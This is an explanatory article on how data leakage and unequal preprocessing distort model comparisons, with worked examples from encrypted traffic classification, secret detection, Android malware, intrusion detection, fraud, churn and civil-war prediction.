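Splitting data by packet instead of by flow favoured complex models in encrypted traffic classification, the task of identifying the website or application behind a connection without reading its contents. In *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) re-examined neural networks that learn general patterns from large amounts of traffic before training on a specific task. One of them, ET-BERT, identified which of 120 websites a packet came from with 97.4% accuracy when packets were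 split at random, but with 28.0% accuracy when all packets from a flow stayed together.

TCP numbers the bytes in each connection from a random starting point, so packets from the same connection have similar sequence numbers. If the data is split by packet, a model can match a test packet to training packets with nearby numbers and copy their label. When Zhao and colleagues randomised the sequence numbers and timestamps in the test packets only, ET-BERT's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 19.5%. When they randomised both fields in the training data as well, accuracy was 52.2%, which suggests that the packets still contained other clues to which connection they came from.

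The packet split also inflated a random forest's score, but by less. Without internet addresses, which ET-BERT does not see either, the forest was 92.6% accurate under the packet split, almost five points behind ET-BERT. Under the flow split, the forest scored higher, with a macro-F1 of 0.394 against ET-BERT's 0.215. The leak had therefore made the complex model look better than the simple one.

The simple model's win is less dramatic than it first appears. The forest needed the addresses to reach its best macro-F1 under the flow split, 0.780. Without them, it barely beat TrafficFormer, another pretrained network, which scored 0.389. The training data also differed between the two splits. For the flow split, Zhao and colleagues cut every class to the size of the smallest, so some of ET-BERT's 69-point fall may come from having fewer training examples. When the task was to classify whole flows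 instead of single packets, a network called netFound reached 90.8% accuracy under a flow split.

Later researchers have adopted the stricter split. *ProtoTab* (2026), for example, splits its data by flow, citing earlier drops of more than 20 points.

### Copied code in SecretBench

SecretBench is a widely used dataset for training models to find secrets, such as passwords and access keys, that programmers have left in source code. In *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026) examined the 200 characters on each side of every candidate secret. Of the 97,479 samples, 69.3% had an exact copy and another 8.7% had a near-copy.

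To find near-copies, they compared the names and literal values in each pair of samples using Jaccard similarity:

*J = number of shared items ÷ number of distinct items in either sample*

Two samples with ten distinct items each, nine of them shared, have a similarity of 9 ÷ 11 = 0.82. A pair counted as near-copies if this similarity exceeded 0.8 and a similar measure that included repeated items exceeded 0.7.

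Soltaniani and Ghafari then trained four models on 23,352 samples in seven programming languages. They evaluated the models first on all the samples, then with each set of exact copies reduced to one, and finally on test samples with no copy or near-copy anywhere. The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Model | All samples | Exact copies removed | Unique test samples |
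|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT, fully trained | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| GraphCodeBERT, mostly fixed | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| LSTM | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

GraphCodeBERT is a transformer, a type of large neural network, pretrained on source code. In the "mostly fixed" version, only a small added classifier learned from SecretBench. An LSTM is a smaller network that processes text in order.

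The random forest gained most from the copies. Its score fell by 0.24 between the first and last tests, compared with 0.15 for the LSTM and 0.07 for the fully trained transformer. The transformer stayed first and the forest last, and the two models between them were statistically tied throughout. But the gap between first and last grew from 0.08 to 0.25. Someone might reasonably accept a score 0.08 lower to save computing time, but on the unique samples the forest missed 44% of the secrets.

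Some of the fall may have causes other than inflation. Removing exact copies cut the dataset to 10,226 samples, leaving less training data. The last test also changed the mix of training samples, and code that nobody has copied may be harder to classify for other reasons.

### A reversal in Android malware detection

In 2024, *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* documented a case in which copies reversed the ranking of two models, even though the data were split by time. A random forest used a list of 2,970 features for each app, and a graph neural network used a map of the app's program calls. The researchers trained both models on older apps and tested them on newer ones, in eight successive time windows.

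Many of the newer apps had feature values identical to those of older apps. A paper-folding app and a Barcelona radio app, for instance, matched because their developers had used the same app-building service. The two differed mainly in their web content, which the features did not capture.

The graph network gives each app an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. The researchers counted a test app as leaked if its features exactly matched those of a training app, or if the two embeddings had a cosine similarity of about 0.9998 or more, where 1 means they point in the same direction. They removed every leaked app from the test set so that they could compare both models on the same remaining apps. In many windows, more than half of the test apps were leaked.

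The researchers compared balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on malicious and harmless apps, because removing apps changed the proportion of malware. The forest scored higher than the graph network in all eight windows when every test app was included, but the network scored higher in seven when the leaked apps were removed. In the sixth window, removing them lowered the forest's score from 0.886 to 0.574 and the network's from 0.875 to 0.781.

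A working detector also has to judge familiar apps, so the forest's original win was a real advantage on that stream of apps. The researchers therefore built a combined detector that gave each app the majority label of any matching training apps and used the model when there were no matches. With the lookup, the graph network beat the forest on the complete test data, whether or not the forest had the same lookup. The score without copies had shown which model was better on apps that the lookup couldn't label.

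### Withholding one device at a time

AgriEdge, Galal's rebuilt version of Edge-IIoTset, contains normal traffic from four kinds of farm sensor and from a device that uses Modbus, a protocol for controlling equipment such as pumps and valves. Galal withheld each device in turn, trained six models on the rest, and tested them on the withheld device's normal traffic and 20% of the attack traffic. The table gives balanced accuracy.

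| Model | Soil moisture | Water level | pH | Temperature and humidity | Modbus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.9997 | 0.9998 | 0.9994 | 0.9121 | 0.8164 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.6153 | 0.6248 | 0.6158 | 0.6022 | 0.8068 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.9997 | 0.9999 | 0.9995 | 0.9385 | 0.7464 |
| Decision tree | 0.9997 | 0.9999 | 0.9995 | 0.9161 | 0.6793 |
| Random forest | 0.9997 | 0.9998 | 0.9995 | 0.9118 | 0.5083 |
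| Logistic regression | 0.9880 | 0.9885 | 0.9880 | 0.9106 | 0.4877 |

On three of the four sensors, the random forest was joint best or within 0.0001 of the best. On Modbus, the fourth, it did little better than chance. Naive Bayes was the worst model on those three sensors and the second best on Modbus.

The forest's macro-F1 on Modbus was 0.3098. Given AgriEdge's record counts, these two scores are consistent with a forest that flagged essentially every attack but also about 98% of the normal Modbus traffic. It had apparently learned what normal sensor traffic looks like and treated anything else as an attack.

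The forest scored 0.9988 under a random split, which measures how well a detector will do on devices already in its training data. Withholding Modbus measures how well it will do when a farm connects its first pump controller without retraining the detector. The forest can be an excellent choice for the first situation and a poor one for the second, so a change in ranking between these splits doesn't prove either ranking wrong. It would be evidence of leakage only if both splits were meant to measure the same thing.

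The random split also leaks data, because it puts packets from the same session and attack burst in both the training and test sets. Galal therefore treats the random-split scores as an upper limit. A split that kept each session together but included every device in the training data would help separate the effect of leakage from the effect of testing on a new device.

The evidence about Modbus is limited because AgriEdge has only one device of this kind and each result comes from a single run. Other control equipment might produce a different ranking.

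### Splitting by date

Even without copies, a random split lets a model train on records from later dates than the ones it is tested on. If prices rise sharply in June, a model trained on some June sales will predict the other June sales better than a model trained only on sales from January to May.

*TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) measured how the choice of split affects model rankings on industrial data, such as delivery times and loan defaults. The researchers made three time splits and three random splits of each dataset, keeping the sizes equal, and trained each model with 15 random seeds. On six datasets, XGBoost's lead over ordinary neural networks was smaller under the time splits than under the random ones. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that boosted trees may be less robust to change over time and may exploit time-based leakage when the split is random.

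TabR and ModernNCA, two neural networks that look up similar training records, had beaten strong boosted trees on older benchmarks. On TabReD's time splits, their average ranks were 6.0 and 5.6, behind a plain neural network at 5.0 and XGBoost at 2.9. This may be because old records don't predict new ones well, but TabReD's datasets also have many more features than the older benchmarks, which could make useful neighbours harder to find.

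Researchers often can't split data by time because the dates are missing. Rubachev and colleagues reviewed 100 datasets from existing benchmarks and found leaks in 11. Of those without such faults, 53 might have changed over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed for a time split. There is also more than one way to make a time split. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) compares TabReD's time split with a random split and a revised time split.

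### What strict splits cost

A strict split can leave the training or test set with no examples of some classes. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026) tested a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, in which different attacks took place on different days. Under a random split, all three had a macro-F1 of about 0.8. When trained on the first 60% of the recording and tested on the rest, all three scored about 0.02. Seven types of attack had no training examples, and the forest detected none of them. CIC-IDS2017 poses a similar problem, because its attacks also took place on different days.

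A score of 0.02 is almost no help in judging which model is better at recognising known attacks. To keep every class in both the training and test sets, the researchers also split each class separately, training on its earliest 60% and testing on its latest 40%. The scores returned to about 0.8. They conclude that known attacks changed little over the recording. But this split can cut through an attack burst, so closely related flows may still have been in both sets. Keeping bursts whole while having every attack in both sets requires at least two bursts of each attack, and many datasets have only one.

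Strict splits also make scores less stable. In TabReD, results generally varied more between random seeds under time splits than under random ones. Grouping reduces the number of independent tests. AgriEdge, for example, has more than a million records but only five devices to withhold. Repeating the comparison with different groups or cut-off dates shows whether the winner depends on one unusual group.

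A split can be stricter than the intended use requires. If a farm will always retrain its detector before connecting new equipment, testing on a device withheld from training penalizes models for a weakness that won't matter in use. Similarly, a team that retrains every week should test on the following week's traffic, since a test on traffic from a year later could favour a different model.

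## Fit every preprocessing step on the training data alone

Preprocessing the data before splitting it can undermine a comparison, even if the split itself is careful. Many preprocessing steps compute something from the records, such as an average or a list of useful features. If a step uses all the records, information about the test data can reach the model even though the training data contain no test records.

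A step that uses only one record at a time, such as taking the logarithm of a byte count, needs no fitting and gives the same result before or after the split. Five common steps do need to be fitted to the data.

| Step | What it learns | What leaks if it uses test records |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Mean and spread of each feature | Test features |
| Filling gaps | Typical values, or a model that predicts missing ones | Test features, sometimes test labels |
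| Selecting features | Which features go with the label | Test labels |
| Target encoding | Average label of each category | Test labels |
| Oversampling | Where the rare records lie | Near-copies of test records |

Suppose three training connections last 2, 4 and 6 seconds, and a test connection lasts 20. Scaling subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The training values have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.6, so the test connection becomes 9.8, far outside the training range. If the scaling is fitted on all four values, the mean is 8 and the standard deviation is 7.1, so the same connection becomes 1.7 and looks ordinary. In a dataset with thousands of records, one connection would hardly change the mean or standard deviation, so this leak is usually tiny.

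### The correct order

Cross-validation divides the records into parts called folds and tests the model on each fold after training it on the others. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, recommend treating preprocessing as part of training. This means fitting each step on the training folds alone, then applying it to the test fold without refitting.

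```
for each fold:
    test  = records in this fold
    train = records in all other folds

    for each step in (fill gaps, encode, scale, select features):
        fit the step on train
        train = apply the step to train
        test  = apply the step to test    # no refitting

    train = oversample(train)             # test stays as recorded
    model = fit(train)
    score the model on test
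```

Researchers should oversample only the training data, because the test data should keep the mix of classes that the model will be used on. If they also tune settings, they need to repeat the same loop within the training data.

Some software, such as the pipelines in the Python library scikit-learn, automatically fits preprocessing steps on the training data alone. But the user guide for LIBSVM, a popular program for training classifiers, recommended scaling the whole dataset before splitting it. Moscovich and Rosset read the 20 papers published in *Science* between January 2017 and July 2018 that used cross-validation or a similar split, and concluded that seven had preprocessed the whole dataset first.

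The order of steps matters in intrusion detection too. Bouke and Abdullah (2023), in *An empirical study of pattern leakage impact during data preprocessing*, trained six kinds of model on three standard intrusion datasets, with and without this leakage. The leakage raised accuracy, and some models were more sensitive to it than others.

### The size of five leaks

Sharma measured the effects of five leaks on eight datasets, six public and two synthetic, with 150 to 6,366 records each. The models were logistic regression, k-nearest neighbours (k = 5) and a random forest of 50 trees. Sharma made five random splits of each dataset and ran every model on every split with and without each leak, which gave 600 paired comparisons (8 datasets × 3 models × 5 splits × 5 leaks).

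The next table shows the average inflation in points of ROC-AUC, where one point is 0.01. Results from the same dataset are not independent, so Sharma averaged them within each dataset and calculated the intervals from the eight averages.

| Leak | Inflation | 95% interval | Datasets with inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target encoding on all records | 2.42 | 0.62 to 4.89 | 8 of 8 |
| Feature selection on all records | 1.93 | 0.63 to 3.39 | 7 of 8 |
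| Copies of 20% of test records in training | 1.52 | 0.40 to 2.80 | 7 of 8 |
| Scaling on all records | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 | 4 of 8 |
| Filling gaps with medians of all records | −0.11 | −0.28 to 0.02 | 2 of 8 |

The first three leaks, which use test labels or whole test records, had statistically significant effects. The other two use only the test features, and their effects were close to zero.

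Sharma also broke down the three larger effects by model.

| Leak | Logistic regression | Nearest neighbours | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target encoding | 2.56 | 2.60 | 2.09 |
| Feature selection | 2.51 | 2.53 | 0.74 |
| Copied test records | 0.65 | 1.35 | 2.55 |

Leaked feature selection favours the two simpler models, logistic regression and nearest neighbours. For example, based on these averages, a forest that was truly 1 point better than either would appear about 0.8 points worse. Copied records favour the forest instead. Target encoding inflated all three models by similar amounts, so it would reverse only close comparisons.

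These figures cannot be used to correct a published result, because the effects varied greatly between datasets. Leaked feature selection added 5.11 points on a small synthetic dataset and nothing on a breast cancer dataset, where the models already scored about 0.985 and had little room to improve. Sharma also did not report intervals for the separate models. The benchmark shows which models a leak is likely to favor, but finding out whether a leak changed the winner of a particular comparison requires rerunning that comparison.

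### Selecting features with the test labels

Sharma's deliberately severe feature-selection test added 150 to 300 columns of random noise to each dataset, then kept the 25 columns most closely related to the label. With so many columns, some will match the labels by chance. Chance matches found using only the training labels usually fail on the test data, but selection using all the labels favours columns that also happen to match the test labels, so the model appears to have found a real pattern.

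The effect can be much larger in small datasets with many features. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) predicted three characteristics from brain scans, keeping only the most relevant 5% of features. The following results are correlations between predicted and actual values (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) in a dataset of about 400 to 600 people.

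| Characteristic | Selection on training data | Selection on all data |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Reasoning score | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Attention problems | 0.01 | 0.48 |

The leak inflated performance most when the real signal was weakest. Without the leak, the model could not predict attention problems at all, but with it, the model seemed to predict them better than a correctly built model predicted reasoning scores. The leak had the least effect in the largest dataset, which had nearly 8,000 people. Rosenblatt and colleagues used only ridge regression, so their results show how large the inflation can be but not which kinds of model it affects most.

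### Encoding categories by their average label

Target encoding replaces a category with the average label of its records. If 30% of the connections from one internet provider are attacks, the provider's name becomes 0.3. This is convenient when a feature has too many categories for one-hot encoding.

The leak is easy to calculate for a useless category. Suppose that half of all records are attacks, that the category has nothing to do with attacks, and that five records share each category. If the average includes the test record's own label, the expected value for a test record that is an attack is

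*(1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 5 = 0.6*

For a normal test record, it is (0 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 5 = 0.4. A useless feature separates the two classes because the average used to encode each test record includes that record's own label. With *c* records in each category, the gap between the classes is 1/*c*, so the leak is worst when categories are small.

Sharma's experiments with a random category show the same pattern, with the inflation for logistic regression falling from 5.87 points with about two records per category to 2.87 with five, 1.24 with ten and 0.61 with fifty. Features such as internet addresses and device names carry the greatest risk because they often have many categories with only a few records each.

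Computing the averages from training data alone protects the test score, but a training record's own label can still enter its encoding. The feature then appears more predictive in training than it will be on new data, and the model relies on it too much. Sharma's clean version therefore excluded each training record's own label from that record's encoding.

### Oversampling before the split

When one class is rare, researchers often create extra examples of it. The most common method is SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique. It picks a rare record *x*, finds a similar record *y* of the same class, and places a new one at a random point on the line between them:

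*new record = x + δ × (y − x)*, with *δ* between 0 and 1

For example, suppose attack A lasts 2 seconds and has 10 packets, and attack B lasts 4 seconds and has 20. With *δ* = 0.1, the new record lasts 2.2 seconds and has 11 packets, so it is almost a copy of A. If a later split puts A in the test data and the new record in the training data, nearest neighbours will use the new record to label A correctly. Without the new record, the closest training record to A might be a normal connection with 3 seconds and 12 packets, and nearest neighbours would mislabel A.

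Oversampling before the split also puts synthetic records in the test set, and the rare class then typically makes up half of it. Precision and F1 therefore measure performance as if attacks were as common as normal traffic.

Hayat and Magnier (2025), in *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance*, made this mistake on purpose to show that a high score can mean little. They used a popular dataset of 284,807 card payments, 492 (0.17%) of them fraudulent. They applied SMOTE to the whole dataset before splitting it, then trained a very small neural network.

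| Neurons in hidden layer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.976 | 0.939 | 0.958 |
| 4 | 0.980 | 0.983 | 0.982 |
| 16 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 0.996 |

Even with no hidden layer, the network had a higher F1 score than some elaborate published systems. One of these systems, which combined automatic feature selection, an attention mechanism and a network for sequences, had an F1 of 0.952. Hayat and Magnier found that its developers had also oversampled before splitting the data, so the scores don't show that the small network is as good.

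The change in the test data alone makes the scores misleading. The reported accuracy implies that about half the test records were frauds, and the precision and recall imply that the network with no hidden layer raised false alarms on about 2.3% of legitimate payments. On the original data, this rate would produce about 6,600 false alarms alongside 462 detected frauds. Precision would then be 7% instead of the reported 97.6%, even if the network could detect 93.9% of frauds. Hayat and Magnier did not report a correct run of the same network, so it is unclear how much of that recall came from the leak.

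### A churn audit that puts logistic regression last

Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, ran both versions. The task was to predict which of 7,043 telephone customers would leave, or "churn", as 26.5% of them did. Roy trained ten kinds of model with 15 random seeds, separately varying whether preprocessing came before or after the split and whether the models used SMOTE or class weights. Class weights make mistakes on the rare class count for more during training, without creating any records. The table shows the average F1 score for customers who left.

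| | SMOTE | Class weights |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing before the split | 0.839 | 0.572 |
| Preprocessing after the split | 0.579 | 0.570 |

The wrong order raised the score by 26 points with SMOTE and hardly at all with class weights. Roy's headline figure of 13.1 points is lower because it averages the two. With class weights, only the scaling could leak, and a separate test of leaked scaling also found almost no effect.

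Roy also found that 36.6% of the synthetic training records had at least one "parent" in the test data. This is close to the share expected by chance. With 20% of records in the test data, the probability that at least one of two parents is there is 1 − 0.8², or 36%.

Some of the 26 points come from the change in class balance rather than from these near-copies. SMOTE had raised the share of churners in the test data to half, and F1 rises when the class it measures becomes more common. Predicting that every customer will leave gives an F1 of 0.42 on the original data and 0.67 on the balanced data. But ROC-AUC, which does not depend on the share of churners, also rose by 5.4 points on average across SMOTE and class weights.

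With SMOTE, the wrong order also changed the ranking of the models.

| Model | F1, SMOTE after the split | F1, SMOTE before the split |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.629 | 0.780 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.628 | 0.858 |
| Neural network | 0.523 | 0.825 |
| Decision tree | 0.519 | 0.810 |

With the leak, logistic regression fell from first of the ten models, virtually tied with gradient boosting, to last. It gained least because it cannot fit small clusters of near-copies. Someone who saw only the leaky results would conclude that the task needed a more complex model. But logistic regression's first place depends on the metric. In accuracy, averaged over SMOTE and class weights, it ranked eighth even with the correct order.

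### Filled gaps in civil war prediction

Filling in missing values using test data had almost no effect in Sharma's benchmark, but in civil war research it repeatedly made complex models falsely appear to beat simpler ones. Kapoor and Narayanan checked 12 papers that predicted civil war and shared their code and data. They found errors in four, the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression.

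In the earliest of these, Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) compared a random forest with three logistic regression models. More than 95% of the values in their test data were missing, and 70 of the 90 features had no test values. They filled the gaps in the training and test data together, using a method that took the outcome, war or peace, as one of its inputs. The filled values in each test record therefore depended on the answer the models were supposed to predict.

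The forest could use this information better than logistic regression could. For example, the method gave peaceful years values within a narrow range for the share of agricultural exports in a country's economy. As with port numbers, a tree can pick out such a range but logistic regression cannot.

Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) then reused the filled dataset. Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the results of all three studies and corrected the gap-filling. The table gives the highest ROC-AUC in each group of models.

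| Study | Logistic regression, leaky | Complex models, leaky | Logistic regression, corrected | Complex models, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Wang | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Logistic regression scored higher in two studies and 0.01 lower in the third. It also scored higher, 0.80 to 0.77, when Kapoor and Narayanan tested Wang's models only on years after the training period. The logistic regression models did this well even though political scientists had designed them to explain past wars and had not tuned them for prediction.

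The corrected figures for the first study are less reliable than the others. The original method could not fill a column that had no values in the test set without also using the training data, so Kapoor and Narayanan had to use a different one. They also caution that a test set with 95% of its values missing is a poor basis for judging any model.

A simulation supports their explanation. They created a dataset with one feature, whose average was 0 for peace and 1 for war, with enough overlap to limit any model's expected accuracy to about 69%. They then deleted a growing share of the values and filled the gaps in the training and test data together. The forest's measured accuracy rose as they deleted more values, even though the data contained less real information.

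The fourth study instead included proxies for the label among its features, such as counts of wars in progress. After the correction, the best complex models were no more accurate than repeating the previous year's outcome, a rule that was right 97.5% of the time.

### Steps that ignore the labels

Sharma filled each gap with the column's median, which does not depend on the labels. Many researchers consider it safe to run such steps before splitting the data. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook, says that beforehand choosing the features with the highest variance gives those features no unfair advantage, because the choice does not involve the labels. Moscovich and Rosset showed that label-free steps can still bias the results in either direction.

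One of their examples involves rare categories. Suppose there are 20 equally common categories, each with its own fixed outcome, and the dataset has 20 training records and one test record. Before splitting, a researcher groups every category that appears only once as "rare", and the model predicts 0 for that group. The test record's category is sure to appear at least once, because the test record itself counts. It ends up in the rare group only if no training record shares it:

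*(1 − 1/20)²⁰ = 0.36*

A new record does not count towards the grouping, so its category must appear at least twice among the 21 existing records to avoid being treated as rare. The probability that the new record counts as rare is 0.72. In this setup, the average squared error is 1 for a rare record and 0 for any other, so the leak makes the measured error 0.36, half the true error of 0.72. With 100 training records, the difference between the two errors shrinks to 0.03.

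Choosing high-variance features with the test records included can instead make the measured error too high. A feature may be selected because a test record has an extreme value for it, and extreme values tend to produce large errors. New records will usually have more ordinary values. Moscovich and Rosset simulated this by keeping the eight highest-variance features out of 100 and then fitting a linear regression. With 20 to 25 training records, the regression had a larger measured error than a rule that always predicted zero, but a smaller true error. The comparison would have wrongly favored the simpler rule, even though the feature selection used no labels.

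These results are compatible with the near-zero effects that Sharma and Roy found. Every dataset in Sharma's benchmark had at least five times as many records as features, whereas the simulation had at least four times as many features as training records. In Moscovich and Rosset's examples, the bias disappeared as the number of records grew. Sharma's largest effect from filling in missing values, a fall of 0.65 points, came from the dataset with the most features. Adjusting for background variables using all participants at once similarly lowered the correlations in Rosenblatt and colleagues' brain-scan data, by 0.02 to 0.09.

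When a dataset has many more records than features, scaling before the split is unlikely to explain why a simple model beat a complex one. In a small dataset with many features, any step fitted to all the records could be the cause, so the comparison is worth repeating with that step inside the cross-validation loop.

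## Give each model the inputs it needs

Even with a clean split and leak-free preprocessing, a comparison can be unfair if every model gets the same table. Researchers often prepare the data once for all models, but a decision tree can learn well from a table that a neural network learns from badly.

### Scaling the features

Suppose a detector uses two features: the number of bytes a connection sent, and a flag that is 1 if a login failed. It has to label a new connection that is close to two training records.

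| Record | Bytes | Failed login | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 1 | Attack |
| B | 5,300 | 0 | Normal |
| New | 5,200 | 1 | ? |

Nearest neighbours squares the difference in each feature, adds the squares and takes the square root. On the raw numbers, the distances from the new connection are

*to A: √(200² + 0²) = 200*

*to B: √(100² + 1²) = 100.005*

B is nearer, so the model predicts "normal". The failed login added only 0.005 to the distance.

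Standardising expresses each feature in units of its standard deviation. If the standard deviations in the training data are 1,000 bytes and 0.5 for the flag, the distances become

*to A: √(0.2² + 0²) = 0.2*

*to B: √(0.1² + 2²) = 2.002*

Now A is nearer, and the model predicts "attack". A decision tree would give the same answer either way. A support vector machine has the same problem as nearest neighbours because it looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, and that margin is also a distance.

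Standardising can also give a feature too much weight. A flag that is 1 in only 1% of records has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a difference in that flag counts as ten units and can outweigh all the other features. The usual alternative, min-max scaling, maps the smallest value to 0 and the largest to 1. A single very large download then squeezes all the ordinary byte counts near 0, so taking logarithms first often helps.

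Neural networks need scaling because of how they learn. Gradient descent repeatedly moves each weight *w* a small distance down the slope of the error:

*w ← w − η × slope*

The learning rate *η* is usually the same for every weight. In a linear model with squared error, the slope of the error with respect to a weight changes at a rate equal to the average squared value of that weight's feature. If byte counts have a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 1,000, that average is 5,000² + 1,000², or 26 million, while for a flag that is 1 half the time it is 0.5. Training becomes unstable if *η* exceeds 2 divided by the larger average, which is 2 ÷ 26,000,000.

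At that rate, each step removes only one 26-millionth of the error in the flag's weight, and halving the error takes about 18 million steps. After a few thousand steps, the network has learned almost nothing from failed logins. After standardising, both numbers are 1, so the same learning rate suits both weights. This calculation treats the weights separately. Optimisers such as Adam reduce the problem by adjusting the step size for each weight, but very large inputs can still push a network's units into a range where they barely respond.

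### What each kind of model needs

| Model | Scaling | Categories | Order of records | Sequence length and masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, forests, boosted trees | No | Depends on the dataset | Not used | One record at a time |
| Nearest neighbours, support vector machines | Yes | Usually one-hot | Not used | One record at a time |
| Logistic regression, plain neural networks | Yes | One-hot, or learned embeddings for networks | Not used | One record at a time |
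| Recurrent networks (LSTM, GRU) | Yes | One-hot or learned embeddings | Essential | Several real steps, with padding skipped |
| Convolutional networks over time | Yes | One-hot or learned embeddings | Essential | Several real steps, usually of equal length |
| Transformers | Yes | One-hot or learned embeddings | Essential, plus a code for each position | Several real steps, with padding masked |

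Models that use one record at a time can still benefit from history if someone summarises it in a column, such as the number of failed logins in the past minute.

### Windows, padding and masks

Some attacks are visible only across a sequence of network flows. One failed login is ordinary, but fifty in a row suggest password guessing. In *Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?*, Moczkodan and Ragab (2026) turned CIC-IDS2017 into sequences to test whether models can use such patterns. They grouped flows with the same two addresses, two ports and protocol into conversations, put each conversation in time order, and cut it into windows of 20 flows. They gave each window the label of its last flow.

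Most conversations were shorter than 20 flows, so about 73% of the windows needed padding. One way to pad is to repeat the last flow, so a conversation of two flows becomes the first flow followed by 19 copies of the second. Another is to fill the empty positions with zeros and mask them so they don't affect the model's output.

A Transformer needs that instruction in the form of an attention mask. At each position, a Transformer computes a weighted average over the whole sequence. It gives each position *i* a score *sᵢ* and turns the scores into weights:

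*weight of i = exp(sᵢ) ÷ sum of exp(s) over all positions*

Suppose two real flows have scores of 2 and 1, and 18 padded positions have scores of 0. The padding gets 18 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72 + 18), or 64%, of the weight. A mask sets the padded scores to minus infinity, so their weights become 0 and the two real flows get 73% and 27%. A quick way to test a mask is to put random numbers in the padded positions and check whether the predictions change, which means the mask is broken.

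A sequence model also needs more than one step. With a single position, the same formula gives a weight of exp(*s*) ÷ exp(*s*) = 1 whatever the score, so attention has nothing to compare. Moczkodan and Ragab found this fault in a published hybrid of a convolutional network, an LSTM and a Transformer, for which Liu and colleagues (2025) had reported 99.20% accuracy on CIC-IDS2017. The hybrid reshaped each flow into a sequence of length one before the LSTM and again before the Transformer. If a random forest had matched the hybrid, the result would not have shown whether the order of flows helps to detect attacks.

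Short windows handicap models in the same way, but less severely. When Moczkodan and Ragab varied the window length under a random split, the Transformer's macro-F1 was 0.571 with 5 flows, 0.674 with 10 and 0.745 with 20. The LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the flows in order and keeps a running memory, scored 0.664, 0.740 and 0.778. A comparison that used only five-flow windows would have underrated both models, the Transformer more than the LSTM.

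### Nine detectors and two kinds of padding

The main experiment compared nine models. Five used the whole window: an LSTM, a GRU (a simpler recurrent network), a convolutional network over time, a Transformer and a smaller Transformer. The other four used only the last real flow: a random forest, a support vector machine, a plain neural network and a convolutional network that treated the flow's features as an image. Moczkodan and Ragab fitted the scaling on the training data alone. They generally standardised the features, but used min-max scaling for the models that took images. They trained every model with three random seeds.

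Most earlier studies had used a random split and repeated the last flow as padding. Moczkodan and Ragab started with that set-up, then tried a grouped split that kept each conversation on one side of the split. For the grouped split, they also switched the padding to zeros with a mask. To separate the effect of the split from that of the padding, they also ran the sequence models with zeros and a mask under the random split. The table shows macro-F1.

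| Model | Random split, repeated flow | Random split, zeros and mask | Grouped split, zeros and mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.769 | Same input | 0.778 |
| LSTM | 0.776 | 0.76 | 0.753 |
| GRU | 0.762 | 0.74 | 0.736 |
| Convolutional network over time | 0.754 | 0.71 | 0.733 |
| Transformer | 0.775 | 0.53 | 0.549 |
| Smaller Transformer | 0.685 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

In the first column, the forest, the LSTM and the Transformer are tied, since their scores differ by less than the variation between seeds. In the last column, the forest leads the Transformer by 0.229. The middle column shows that changing the padding lowered the Transformer's score by 0.24 with the split unchanged, and that changing the split afterwards made almost no difference. Without the middle column, a reader would probably conclude, wrongly, that the Transformer had memorised conversations and that the grouped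 split had exposed this.

The choice of padding scheme could not affect the forest, because the last real flow is the same under both. The forest's large lead therefore comes from a change that affected only the sequence models.

It is less clear why the Transformer did so badly with the mask. Moczkodan and Ragab argue that it had relied on the repeated flow as a clue, since the number of copies reveals how short the conversation was, which may be related to the type of attack. But the LSTM lost the same clue and its score fell by only 0.017, so the real flows must contain enough information for a much better score than 0.53. The Transformer may instead have trained badly with the mask. The learning-rate search used only repeated-flow padding, and the Transformer's flows went through an image-processing step that the LSTM's did not. Running the masked Transformer with a new learning-rate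 search and without the image step would help settle the question.

The models' ranking on false alarms also reversed. In the usual set-up, the Transformer raised false alarms on 0.04% of normal windows and the forest on 0.16%. Under the grouped split with zeros and a mask, the Transformer's rate rose to 2.7%, while the forest's fell slightly to 0.14%. Moczkodan and Ragab did not separate the effects of padding and split on false alarms, but the padding is the more likely cause here as well.

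A third split, by date, was useless for ranking the models because only two of the 13 classes appeared in the test data. A model that labeled everything normal would have scored about 0.50, and all nine models scored between 0.48 and 0.52.

### The Transformer's score on full windows

Moczkodan and Ragab also scored the sequence models on only the windows with 20 real flows, which needed no padding. The Transformer reached a macro-F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.86 for the GRU and 0.85 for the LSTM. They describe this as the best result of the experiment and conclude that the Transformer is the strongest model when it receives complete sequences.

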